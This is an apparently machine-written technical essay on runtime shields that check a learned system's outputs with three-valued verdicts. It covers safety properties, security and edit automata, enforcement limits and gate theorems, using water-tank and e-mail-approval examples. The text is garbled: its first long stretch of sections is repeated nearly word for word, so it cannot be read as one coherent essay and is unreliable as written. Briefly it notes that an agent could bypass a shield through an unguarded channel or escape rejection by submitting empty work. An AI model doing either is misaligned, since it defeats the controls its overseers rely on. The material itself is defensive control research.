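# Runtime shields with three-valued verdicts for learned systems

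## What a runtime shield does and what its three verdicts mean

A runtime shield checks each output of a learned system against a constraint while the system runs, before the output takes effect. It then allows the output, holds it back, replaces it or stops the run. The learned system can be a controller, a policy or a language model whose behaviour comes from training, such as one that sets the valve of a water tank, steers a drone or sends e-mail for a company. The shield treats this system as a black box that proposes outputs.

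The simplest checks have two verdicts, allowed and forbidden. A shield with three verdicts adds "unresolved", for moments when the constraint is neither satisfied nor violated. In its basic form, it releases an output when the constraint is satisfied, withholds it while the constraint is unresolved, and halts the run when the constraint is violated. Most of these ideas predate today's language models. Researchers gave the unresolved verdict a formal meaning in temporal logic in 2006, and shields that correct a system's actions date from 2015.

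### Why check the outputs and not the policy

An engineer would rather prove, before deployment, that the learned system can never break the constraint, but this is hard for neural networks. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, review the methods for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The easiest question they treat is whether any input within a small range can lead the network to a forbidden action in a single decision. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and no reading within the sensor's noise may make the network choose "forward". Even this question is NP-hard, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute bounds on the network's outputs, but the bounds can be too coarse to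 settle the question.

Verifying one decision also reveals little about a whole run. A policy that behaves well at each step may still reach an unsafe state, because errors accumulate and the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next. To rule this out, a verifier has to combine the policy, a model of its environment and an automaton for the rule, and the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system. Marzari and colleagues call the task intractable for high-dimensional or long-horizon settings. Testing cannot replace verification, because no set of tests can rule out a rare failure.

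Checking a system at run time is a much smaller job than proving it correct, because a proof has to cover every possible run, while a run-time check only has to establish whether the current run is still allowed. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) note in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that for most logics this problem has far lower complexity, and that it needs no model of the system that produces the run. A shield is present in every run, so it largely avoids the usual objection to run-time checking, which is that an engineer can learn nothing about other runs from checking one.

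Sometimes a runtime shield is the operator's only option. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) discusses language-model agents in military staff work, where the models are bought from a vendor that updates them on its own schedule. The buyer cannot retrain them, but can engineer the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a similar approach for learned controllers in mobile phone networks, which act on a loop of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Engineers leave the learned policy unverified and verify only the fallback, a simpler controller that takes over when they do not trust the learned one, and the condition for switching to it. The fallback and the switching condition are both small and deterministic.

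A shield's protection depends on how accurate its model is and on whether the system's actions pass through the shield. A shield can keep a system out of every state that its model labels a collision, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Kekatos and colleagues likewise limit their claims to actions that pass through the interface. If an agent has a second, unguarded way to send a message, it can bypass the shield.

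### Traces, safety properties and two examples

A trace is the sequence of events in a run. A run may have no planned end, so its trace may be infinite, but at any moment we have seen only a finite initial part of it, called a prefix. A safety property is a rule for which any violation shows up in some finite prefix and cannot be undone by later events. The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment.

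*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two examples about water. "The level never falls below 1 litre" is an invariant, so it can be checked from a single reading. "Once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is also a safety property, but checking it requires remembering when the valve opened. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because a late drone may still arrive, so no finite prefix proves a breach. "The drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a breach can be proved once the deadline passes.

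Suppose an office assistant runs on a language model and writes messages to clients. Its constraint, the approval rule, is that nothing may go out until a manager has approved, and one approval covers the rest of the run. Bauer and colleagues discuss nearly the same rule, in which nothing bad may happen until a program has called its initialisation function. Their formula also requires the program to make that call at some point. The approval rule doesn't require an approval, so the assistant obeys it even if nobody ever approves, as long as nothing goes out.

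Suppose a tank must hold between 1 and 99 litres. Each second, a drain removes 0 or 1 litre, and an inlet, when open, adds 1 or 2. Whenever the inlet opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. A learned controller chooses whether the inlet is open or closed, but doesn't control the drain or how much the open inlet adds. This example uses its own whole-litre numbers but is modelled on a hot-water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues use. In their version, the flows vary continuously and the learner tries to save heating energy.

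An important difference between the two examples for shields is that a message can wait in a queue for an hour without harm, while the tank keeps filling or draining whatever the shield does.

### From proposal to effect

A monitor reads the trace and issues a verdict but changes nothing. Bauer and colleagues likewise describe runtime verification as detecting violations and satisfactions without changing the program's behaviour. A shield uses the verdict to act on outputs before they take effect.

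Suppose the assistant proposes a message to a client at 9:00. The shield intercepts it on the way to the mail server, and the monitor updates the status of the approval rule. The trace contains no approval and no sent message, so the verdict is unresolved and the shield withholds the message. The run continues, and the assistant can do other work. At 9:20 the manager approves. The verdict changes to satisfied, and the shield releases the message and allows any later ones. If a message had instead reached the client at 9:10 by some other route, the verdict would have changed permanently to violated, because a later approval can't precede a message already sent, and the shield would have halted the run.

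| Verdict | State of the constraint | Basic response | Other responses a designer might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | It holds | Release the output | Release it and log the reasons |
| Unresolved | Neither settled as holding nor as broken | Withhold the output while the run continues | Ask an operator; use a fallback; release it provisionally |
| Violated | It is broken | Halt the run, or the learned system's control of it | Refuse this one output and carry on; switch to a fallback |

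A shield can respond to the same verdict in different ways, depending on how it is configured. In the shield that Kekatos and colleagues describe, a setting called the blocking set lists the verdicts on which the shield refuses an agent's call to a software tool. When the verdict is "presumably violated", the shield passes the call to a human operator under the narrower version of the set and refuses it outright under the precautionary version, even if the evidence is identical. Neither version includes "presumably satisfied", so a call with that verdict goes through even though the verdict is not conclusive.

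A designer has to specify what happens in place of a refused output, because withholding a command or halting the controller still affects the system. In the tank, if the shield withholds the command "open", the inlet stays closed, which affects the level. If it halts the controller, the drain keeps running. For drones, the overview in *Communications of the ACM* mentions braking or landing as possible fallbacks.

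A monitor can evaluate either the current trace or the trace with the proposed action added, and the verdicts may differ. At 9:00 the approval rule is unresolved on the current trace, but it is violated if the proposed message is added as if already sent. The shield blocks the message either way, but if it evaluates the second trace and halts on every violation, it ends the run over a message that was never sent. Confusing the two traces is probably the easiest way to misread a paper on shields, since authors do not always say which one they mean. Kekatos and colleagues evaluate the trace with the proposal added. Their shield applies each tool call to a shadow copy of its world model, evaluates the constraints there, rolls the effect back, and commits the call only if the policy permits it. A refused call therefore leaves the real state unchanged, and the agent can try something else.

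For the tank, looking one step ahead is not enough. Say the level is 95 litres, the inlet has been closed for a while, and the controller proposes to open it. One second later the level can be at most 97, which is safe. But the three-second rule prevents the controller from closing the inlet for two more seconds, and if the inlet adds 2 litres each second while the drain removes nothing, the level reaches 101. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before its readings show anything abnormal.

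Updating the status also takes care. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, for instance when a record moves, a channel opens and a label changes. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor which enters each fact as a separate step will stretch every time limit in its rules. A three-second limit would no longer be three seconds long, and nothing would flag the error.

### Why a verdict may be unresolved

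At 9:00 the approval rule is unresolved because either an approval or an unapproved message may come next. Bauer and colleagues define the verdict by what can follow the prefix, meaning the events observed so far. It is true if every continuation satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Bollig proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) that a true or false verdict never changes with further observation, so only an inconclusive one can change. When a rule is unresolved because it depends on future events, waiting is sensible, at least if the output will still be useful later.

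Under the same definition, no prefix, however long, guarantees that the tank's level will always stay between 1 and 99 litres, so the verdict on that invariant stays unresolved unless the level leaves that range. A shield that withheld every command while the verdict was unresolved would never let the controller act. A workable shield tests something narrower, roughly whether the constraint holds now and can still be kept after this action. "Satisfied" then means something weaker than it does for the approval rule, so a reader has to check which sense a given system uses.

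Missing or noisy evidence can leave a verdict unresolved even when the facts are already fixed. Suppose the tank's gauge is accurate to within 2 litres and reads 98. The true level is between 96 and 100, and some of those values break the rule. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) defines this case for records of AI agents that work together. A violation is "supported" if every run that fits the records breaks the rule, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" if the records fit both kinds. In the paper's example, a complete admission log settles whether a system admitted two copies as independent, but the public transcript fits either answer. The paper also requires that removing records never reverse a verdict, though it may turn one into "unknown". Waiting is of little use in such cases unless somebody finds the missing record or takes a better measurement.

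*Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with gates that check the work of AI agents, defines missing evidence narrowly. Its verdicts are PASS, REJECT and INCAPACITY, and a gate may return INCAPACITY only if somebody has invoked it wrongly or if a file it depends on is absent or unreadable. Empty or malformed work from the agent does not qualify, because the paper counts "nothing to check" as an answer. This seems right to me for any shield whose third verdict has milder consequences than a violation, since a learned system could otherwise escape rejection by submitting empty work.

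## What a runtime shield does and what its three verdicts mean

A runtime shield is a component that checks each output of a learned system against a constraint before the output takes effect. It then lets the output through, holds it back, replaces it or stops the run. A learned system here means a controller, policy or language model whose behaviour comes from training. It might set the valve of a water tank, steer a drone or send e-mail for a company. The shield treats it as a black box that proposes outputs.

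The simplest checks have two verdicts, allowed and forbidden. A shield with three verdicts adds "unresolved", for moments when the constraint is neither satisfied nor violated. In its basic form, the shield releases an output when the constraint is satisfied, withholds it while the constraint is unresolved, and halts the run when the constraint is violated. The main ideas predate today's language models. Researchers gave the unresolved verdict a formal meaning in temporal logic in 2006, and shields that correct a system's actions date from 2015.

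### Why check the outputs and not the policy

An engineer would rather prove, before deployment, that the learned system can never break the constraint, but this is hard for neural networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the methods for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The easiest question it covers is whether any input within a small range can lead the network to a forbidden action in a single decision. For example, if a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, no reading within the sensor's noise may make the network choose "forward". Even this question is NP-hard, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute bounds on the network's outputs, but the bounds can be too coarse to settle the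 question.

Verifying one decision also does not show that a whole run is safe. A policy that behaves well at each step may still end up somewhere unsafe, because errors accumulate and its actions determine which situations it meets next. To exclude this, a verifier has to combine the policy, a model of its environment and an automaton for the rule, and the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system. Marzari and colleagues call the task intractable for high-dimensional or long-horizon settings. Tests alone also cannot rule out a rare failure.

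A run-time check is a much smaller job than a proof, because it only has to establish whether the current run is still allowed, while a proof has to cover every possible run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, note that for most logics this problem has far lower complexity and needs no model of the system. A shield is present in every run, which largely answers the usual objection that checking one run teaches an engineer nothing about the others.

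Sometimes the operator has no other option. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) discusses language-model agents in military staff work, where the models are bought-in components that the vendor updates on its own schedule. The buyer cannot retrain them, but can engineer the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a similar approach for learned controllers in mobile phone networks, which act on a loop of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Engineers leave the learned policy unverified and verify only the fallback, a simpler controller that takes over when they do not trust the learned one, and the condition for switching to it. Both are small and deterministic.

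A shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its model of the world and on whether the system's actions pass through it. A shield can keep a system out of every state that its model labels a collision, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Kekatos and colleagues likewise limit their claims to actions that pass through the interface. A shield cannot block messages that an agent sends through another, unguarded channel.

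### Traces, safety properties and two examples

A trace is the sequence of events in a run. A run may have no planned end, so its trace may be infinite, but at any moment we have seen only a prefix, the finite part so far. A safety property is a rule that can only be broken within a finite prefix, and once it is broken, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment.

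Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use water to illustrate the difference between invariants and other safety properties. "The level never falls below 1 litre" is an invariant, which can be checked from a single reading. "Once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is also a safety property, but checking it requires remembering when the valve opened. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because a late drone may still arrive, so no finite prefix proves a violation. It becomes a safety property if the drone must arrive within 30 minutes.

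Suppose an office assistant runs on a language model and writes messages to clients. Under its approval rule, it may not send anything until a manager has given approval. One approval is enough for the rest of the run. Bauer and colleagues discuss a rule with nearly the same form, in which nothing bad may happen until a program has called its initialisation function. Their formula also requires the program to make that call at some point. The approval rule doesn't require approval ever to come, so the assistant obeys it if nobody ever approves and it never sends anything.

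Suppose a tank must hold between 1 and 99 litres. Each second, a drain removes 0 or 1 litre, and an inlet, when open, adds 1 or 2. Whenever the inlet opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet but cannot control the drain or how much the open inlet adds. This example uses its own whole-litre numbers but is modelled on a hot-water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues use, where the flows vary continuously and the learner tries to save heating energy.

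A message can wait in a queue for an hour without harm, but the tank keeps filling or draining whatever the shield does, and this difference matters a good deal for shields.

### From proposal to effect

A monitor reads the trace and issues a verdict but changes nothing. Bauer and colleagues describe runtime verification this way, as detecting violations and satisfactions without changing the program's behaviour. A shield uses the verdict to act on outputs before they take effect.

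Suppose that at 9:00 the assistant proposes a message to a client. The shield intercepts it on the way to the mail server, and the monitor updates the status of the approval rule. The trace contains no approval and no sent message, so the verdict is unresolved and the shield withholds the message. The run continues, and the assistant can do other work. At 9:20 the manager approves. The verdict changes to satisfied, and the shield releases the message and any later ones. If a message had instead reached the client at 9:10 by some other route, the verdict would have become permanently violated, and the shield would have halted the run. The violation is permanent because a later approval cannot precede a message already sent.

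| Verdict | State of the constraint | Basic response | Other responses a designer might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | It holds | Release the output | Release it and log the reasons |
| Unresolved | Open: neither satisfied nor violated | Withhold the output while the run continues | Ask an operator; use a fallback; release it provisionally |
| Violated | It does not hold | Halt the run, or the learned system's control of it | Refuse this one output and carry on; switch to a fallback |

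The same verdict, based on the same evidence, can lead to different responses. In Kekatos and colleagues' shield, the response depends on a setting called the blocking policy, which lists the verdicts on which the shield refuses an agent's call to a software tool. If the verdict is "presumably violated", the shield passes the call to a human operator under the narrower setting and refuses it under the precautionary one. Neither list includes "presumably satisfied", so a call with that verdict goes through even though the verdict is not conclusive.

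A designer has to specify what happens in place of the refused output when the shield withholds a command or halts the controller. In the tank, withholding the command "open" keeps the inlet closed, which affects the level, and halting the controller leaves the drain running. For drones, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions braking or landing as possible fallbacks.

The monitor can judge the trace as it stands or with the proposed action added. At 9:00, the approval rule is unresolved on the current trace, but violated if the proposed message is added as if it had already been sent. The message is held back in both cases, but a shield that judged proposals in advance and halted on every violation would end the run over a message that was never sent. Kekatos and colleagues judge the trace with the proposal added, but refuse only the single call. Their shield applies each tool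 call to a shadow copy of its world model, evaluates the constraints there, rolls the effect back, and commits the call only if the policy permits. A refused call therefore doesn't change the real state, and the agent can try something else.

For the tank, looking one step ahead is not enough. Suppose the level is 95 litres, the inlet has been closed for a while, and the controller proposes to open it. One second later the level can be at most 97, which is still safe. But under the three-second rule the inlet must then stay open for two more seconds, even though closing it is the only action that could help. If it adds 2 litres each second while the drain removes nothing, the level reaches 101. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before anything abnormal shows up.

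Updating the status also takes care, because a single tool call can make several facts true at once. It might move a record, open a channel and change a label. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor which enters each of these facts as a separate step will stretch every time limit in its rules. The time windows drift without raising an alarm, so a three-second limit would no longer correspond to three seconds.

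### Why a verdict may be unresolved

At 9:00 the approval rule is unresolved because later events can still decide it. Either an approval or an unapproved message may come next. Bauer and colleagues give a prefix the verdict true if every continuation satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that further observation never changes a true or false verdict, so only the unresolved one can change. When a verdict is unresolved because of what may still happen, waiting is sensible, at least if the output will still be useful later.

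Under the same definition, no prefix, however long, guarantees that the tank's level will stay between 1 and 99 litres for ever. The verdict on that invariant therefore stays unresolved unless the level leaves that range, when it becomes violated. A shield that blocked every command while the verdict was unresolved would never let the controller do anything. A workable shield needs to check something narrower, roughly whether the constraint holds now and whether the system can still keep it after the proposed action. "Satisfied" then means something weaker than it does for the approval rule.

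Missing or noisy evidence can leave a verdict unresolved even when the facts are already fixed. Suppose the tank's gauge is accurate to within 2 litres and reads 98. The true level is between 96 and 100, and part of that range breaks the rule. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) defines this case for records of AI agents that work together. A violation is "supported" if every run that fits the records breaks the rule, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" if some do and others don't. In the paper's example, whether a system admitted two copies as independent can be determined from a complete admission log but not from the public transcript, which fits either answer. The definition also requires that removing records never reverse a verdict, though it may change one to "unknown". Waiting is of little use here unless somebody finds the missing record or takes a better measurement.

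*Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with gates that check the work of AI agents, defines missing evidence narrowly. A gate returns PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, and it may return INCAPACITY only if the call to the gate is malformed or a file it depends on is absent or unreadable. Empty or malformed work from the agent does not qualify, on the ground that "there was nothing to check" is already an answer. This rule makes sense for any shield whose third verdict has milder consequences than a violation, since a learned system could otherwise escape rejection by submitting empty work.

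A verdict can also be unresolved when the evidence is complete and future events are irrelevant, because the checker cannot reliably interpret the evidence. If the manager replies "looks fine to me", whether that is an approval depends on how one reads the sentence, and a program that matches phrases may get it wrong. Kekatos and colleagues use a component of this kind, which compares free text with a fixed list of cues. A match yields only a presumption, whereas an explicit classification marking yields a definite verdict, so their system has four values: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. Both presumptive values are forms of the unresolved verdict. The designers acknowledge that the phrase matcher has no measured error rate, so "presumably" carries no probability. A person can resolve such a verdict by reading the manager's sentence, but waiting longer cannot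 resolve it.

Doubt about whether the checker is reliable is independent of doubt about what will happen later. In the framework of Kekatos and colleagues, verdicts never depend on future events, because every rule concerns past events or the current state. They note that an obligation such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would change this. Each verdict would then, they note, need two marks, one for whether the rule holds and one for how far to trust the component that judged it.

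## Halting and withholding as means of enforcement, from 2000

Well before anyone applied halting and withholding to language models, computer security researchers worked out which rules a monitor can enforce with them when it sees only the run so far. A monitor that can only halt the run can enforce safety properties and nothing more. If it can also hold events back, it can enforce some further rules, provided the events can be delayed.

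### Security automata

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) described monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. Schneider specified the rules with security automata, which have a countable set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols that stand for the program's steps, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. Before the program takes a step, the monitor passes the matching symbol to the automaton. If the automaton has a transition for the symbol, it moves and the program takes the step. If it has none, the monitor terminates the program.

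The office assistant's approval rule needs two states, "not yet approved" and "approved". In the first state, the automaton has no transition for sending a message. An approval moves it to the second state, which has a transition for every step. Schneider's first example is nearly the reverse, since it forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file.

Schneider also requires that the monitor see every relevant step, including messages sent by obscure means, and be able to stop the program. The program must not be able to alter the automaton's state. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules, so an engineer can write one small automaton for each rule.

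### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider derives the limit from the information available to such a monitor. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. This excludes rules about information flow, because whether a secret influences an output depends on what the output would have been in other runs. The monitor also has no access to future events. The program might stop after a prefix that breaks the rule, so the monitor must forbid that prefix even if a later event would have repaired the violation. Finally, the monitor can only reject a run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

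In one of Schneider's examples, an automaton forbids a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything except serving that customer. It cannot guarantee the service, because the seller may stop acting, and halting the seller doesn't help the customer either. "Every paying customer is eventually served" is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce it.

Halting also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because the violation is final once the time has passed. But the clock keeps running after the monitor halts the program, so halting cannot prevent the violation. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Similarly, a shield can detect that the drone has missed its 30-minute deadline, but stopping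 the drone cannot make it arrive.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

A monitor can observe some events, such as clock ticks, but not prevent them. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating such events from those the monitor controls. If an event outside the monitor's control can turn an allowed run into a violation, the monitor cannot enforce the rule exactly as written.

The approval rule passes this test because only sending a message can break it, and the shield controls sending, even though it cannot cause or prevent the manager's approval. The rule "The manager answers every request within an hour" fails because the shield can neither make the manager answer nor stop time from passing, so it can only report a violation.

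The water tank fails too. When the level is at 1 litre and the inlet is closed, the drain alone can take the level to 0, and the shield does not control the drain. The shield would have to get the inlet open earlier, while the level is still allowed, which in effect means enforcing a stricter rule than the one the engineer wrote.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, make the same distinction for AI agents. Their safeguard can suppress events that the system controls, but not the actions of users or the environment. In their example, an agent helps a user renew her passport. After the agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, she edits a required field. The safeguard cannot prevent the edit, but it can stop the agent from submitting the new draft based on the old check. Alglave and Cousot prove that guarded runs obey the policy if every accepted event passes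 the checks, the policy permits every event that passes, and the event records match what the components returned.

### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that stops every program before its first step prevents a great many violations and is useless. A definition of enforcement therefore has to cover what the monitor lets through as well as what it stops. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give one for runs that may never end. Let σ be the sequence of events that the program tries to perform, and τ the sequence that takes effect after the monitor has intervened. The monitor effectively enforces a rule P if, for every σ:

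- τ obeys P (soundness);
- if σ obeys P, then τ is equivalent to σ (transparency).

The strictest form of equivalence is equality, where two runs have the same events in the same order. A designer may choose a looser form, as long as equivalent runs satisfy the same rules.

These two conditions give a short proof of the limit on halting. Suppose a rule allows some run but forbids one of its prefixes. If the program stops after the prefix, soundness requires the monitor to have halted it before the prefix was complete. If the program completes the allowed run, transparency requires the monitor to have passed every event. A monitor that can only pass an event or halt must do one or the other before later events determine which case applies. It can therefore enforce only rules under which an invalid run can never become valid by continuing.

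Ligatti and colleagues also identify one computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce, the property that forbids everything. Even a program that does nothing violates it, so the monitor has no acceptable output.

### Holding events back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit automata*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's events and insert events on its behalf. At each transition, an edit automaton outputs at most one event and may or may not consume the program's next event. It can therefore take in an event, remember it in its state, and output it later. In that article they assumed that every program eventually ends, but they dropped this assumption in their work on non-safety policies.

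Consider the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A payment on its own violates the rule if the run ends there, and a later confirmation repairs it, so this is not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by acting as a buffer:

| The program proposes | The buffer then holds | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | The payment | Nothing |
| A log entry | The payment and the log entry | Nothing |
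| A confirmation | Nothing | The payment, the log entry and the confirmation, in that order |

The buffer is sound because the payment never takes effect if the confirmation never comes, and a run without payments obeys the rule. It is also transparent, because when a run obeys the rule, the buffer releases the same events in the same order. The events come out late, but the definition of transparency covers only their sequence. The log entry has to wait behind the payment because releasing it first would change the order.

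Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal property", meaning one in which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties (rules that any finite run can still be extended to satisfy), and some properties that are neither. The payment rule belongs to this class because, in a valid infinite run, the buffer infinitely often has no payment outstanding.

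The rule no longer belongs to the class if the payments are numbered and each requires a separate confirmation. In the run "pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3" and so on, every payment is eventually confirmed, but from the first payment on, at least one is always outstanding. A buffer that preserves the order of events can therefore never safely release anything. If the designer treats runs as equivalent when independent payments change places, the buffer can release each payment together with its confirmation.

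A buffer also works only if the confirmation can arrive before the payment is made. The model treats the program's proposals as a fixed sequence, unaffected by the monitor's delays. But if a bank sends the confirmation only after the money arrives, a buffer that holds the payment until confirmation will hold it forever, even though the payment would have gone through without the buffer. The approval rule avoids this problem because a manager can read and approve a message while it is still in the queue.

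Withholding is useful even for rules that halting can enforce. The approval rule is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce it, but only by ending the assistant's run at the first unapproved message. An edit automaton can suppress the message and insert it after the approval. Transparency permits this reordering because the assistant's proposals broke the rule in their original order.

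### Releasing events only on a good verdict

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier turned this idea into a more specific design in work they published in 2012. Their enforcement monitors have a memory for held events and a small set of operations. The monitor evaluates the run as it would be if all the held events and the new one took effect, and the verdict determines the operation:

| Verdict on the run, held events included | Can later events change it? | Operation |
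|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | No | Release everything and stop monitoring |
| Satisfied so far | Yes | Release the held events and the new one |
| Violated so far | Yes | Hold the new event with the others |
| Violated | No | Halt |

For the payment rule, the verdict after a payment is "violated so far", so the monitor holds the payment. The confirmation changes the verdict to "satisfied so far", and the monitor releases both.

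The two middle rows split the three-valued verdict "unresolved". This removes the difficulty with invariants, which stay unresolved as long as they hold. Under the four-way division, a run that has kept the tank's level within its limits is "satisfied so far", and the monitor releases the event at once. But the monitor still doesn't look ahead, so it would release the command that opens the inlet at 95 litres, which makes an overflow unavoidable.

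### A gate on irreversible actions

An agent cannot undo sending an e-mail or transferring money. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules a shield can enforce if it must decide on each such action immediately. His gate receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, which he calls predicates. It allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

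The gate's soundness is defined by bad prefixes, which are finite histories that no continuation can make comply with the rule. Its transparency requirement is stricter than that of Ligatti and colleagues. If the agent's proposals obey the rule, the gate cannot delay them, because the actions that have taken effect must match the proposals at every step, not only once the buffer has emptied. Ray calls this prefixwise transparency.

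Theorem 1 in Ray's paper concerns rules that at least one run can satisfy. A deterministic gate of the kind he considers can enforce such a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's automaton can recognise the rule's good prefixes, the histories that do not yet contain a violation. The automaton has a finite number of control states, registers that store data, and counters that it can keep separately for each recipient or account.

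One direction of the proof constructs the gate. It runs the automaton on the actions that have taken effect and refuses exactly those proposals that would lead to a bad state. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. If the cap is 100 and the agent has already sent a recipient 80 that day, the gate refuses a transfer of 30 and allows one of 20. The gate needs to store only a counter for that recipient and day, but it relies on a trusted clock for the date.

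Conversely, any rule the gate can enforce must be a safety property. If it is not, some infinite run violates the rule even though each of its finite prefixes could still continue into a run that satisfies it. Suppose the agent proposes the steps of this run one by one. At each step, the run could still continue into one that satisfies the rule, so transparency requires the gate to allow the step. The gate therefore allows the whole run. Choosing at random does not help, because the gate would have to allow each step with probability one. Substituting actions does not help either, because the gate may not alter a run that satisfies the rule.

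Proposition 1 applies this to payments. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because blocking it would break transparency if the agent was about to propose the confirmation as well. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. An edit automaton can enforce the rule but Ray's gate cannot, so gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata can.

The proof has a gap as written. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, because a confirmation can always come later. Under Ray's definition of soundness, a gate that allowed everything would therefore count as sound for this rule, and it would be transparent too. The argument works if soundness requires the whole run to obey the rule, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues.

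Irreversibility prevents a monitor from undoing a payment, but a queue can still hold the payment before anyone makes it. Prefixwise transparency excludes the queue, so Ray's claim that gates differ from edit automata because of irreversibility needs some care. The shield that stores the assistant's message at 9:00 and sends it at 9:20 is closer to an edit automaton than to Ray's gate, which would block the message and leave the assistant to propose it again. A designer can use the stronger mechanism, the edit automaton, whenever the action can wait, even if nobody can reverse it afterwards.

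Theorem 1 also assumes that the predicates produce no false alarms and no misses. This is reasonable for a cap on transfers or a rule against sending anything after the user has revoked access. Ray's third example forbids e-mailing personal information to recipients not on an approved list. Deciding whether a text contains personal information requires a fallible judge, so for this rule the theorem guarantees only that the gate acts correctly on the judge's answers. Ray treats fallible judges separately, with statistical guarantees.

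Enforcing a set of rules can be easier than analyzing it, because the gate only has to follow one run, while an engineer may want to know beforehand whether the rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question in general once the rules use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. For a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes caps and revocation, an algorithm can answer it using memory polynomial in the size of the rules.

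### Does a gate have to refuse some safe behaviour?

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook of permitted programs. A program is in the rulebook only if a finite certificate proves that it belongs there, and a machine must be able to check any proposed certificate in finite time. The rulebook is sound if it never permits a program that performs a forbidden operation.

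The impossibility proof starts from the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and, if it stops, performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. A sound rulebook that covered every safe program would supply a finite proof for every computation that never stops, which is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. So every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs.

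Pérez-Acle also directly constructs a safe program that a sound rulebook must omit. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook permits it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. So the search never succeeds, and the program never does anything forbidden. The program is only a constant longer than the rulebook's checking procedure.

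The proof implies that a gatekeeper judging whole programs in advance must refuse some safe programs or leave them unresolved. It refuses them if it must always reach a decision, and leaves them waiting forever if it may keep searching for a certificate.

The proof does not imply this for a shield that checks actions while the program runs. Such a shield doesn't need to know whether the program will ever attempt the forbidden operation, because it lets each permitted operation through and blocks the forbidden one if the program attempts it. The self-referential program can search for its certificate indefinitely without the shield refusing anything. Pérez-Acle lists runtime monitors among the mechanisms that avoid the conditions of the theorem, because they change the execution instead of classifying the program. The result is compatible with Ray's theorem, in which a gate with perfect predicates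 enforces a suitable safety property without altering any obedient run.

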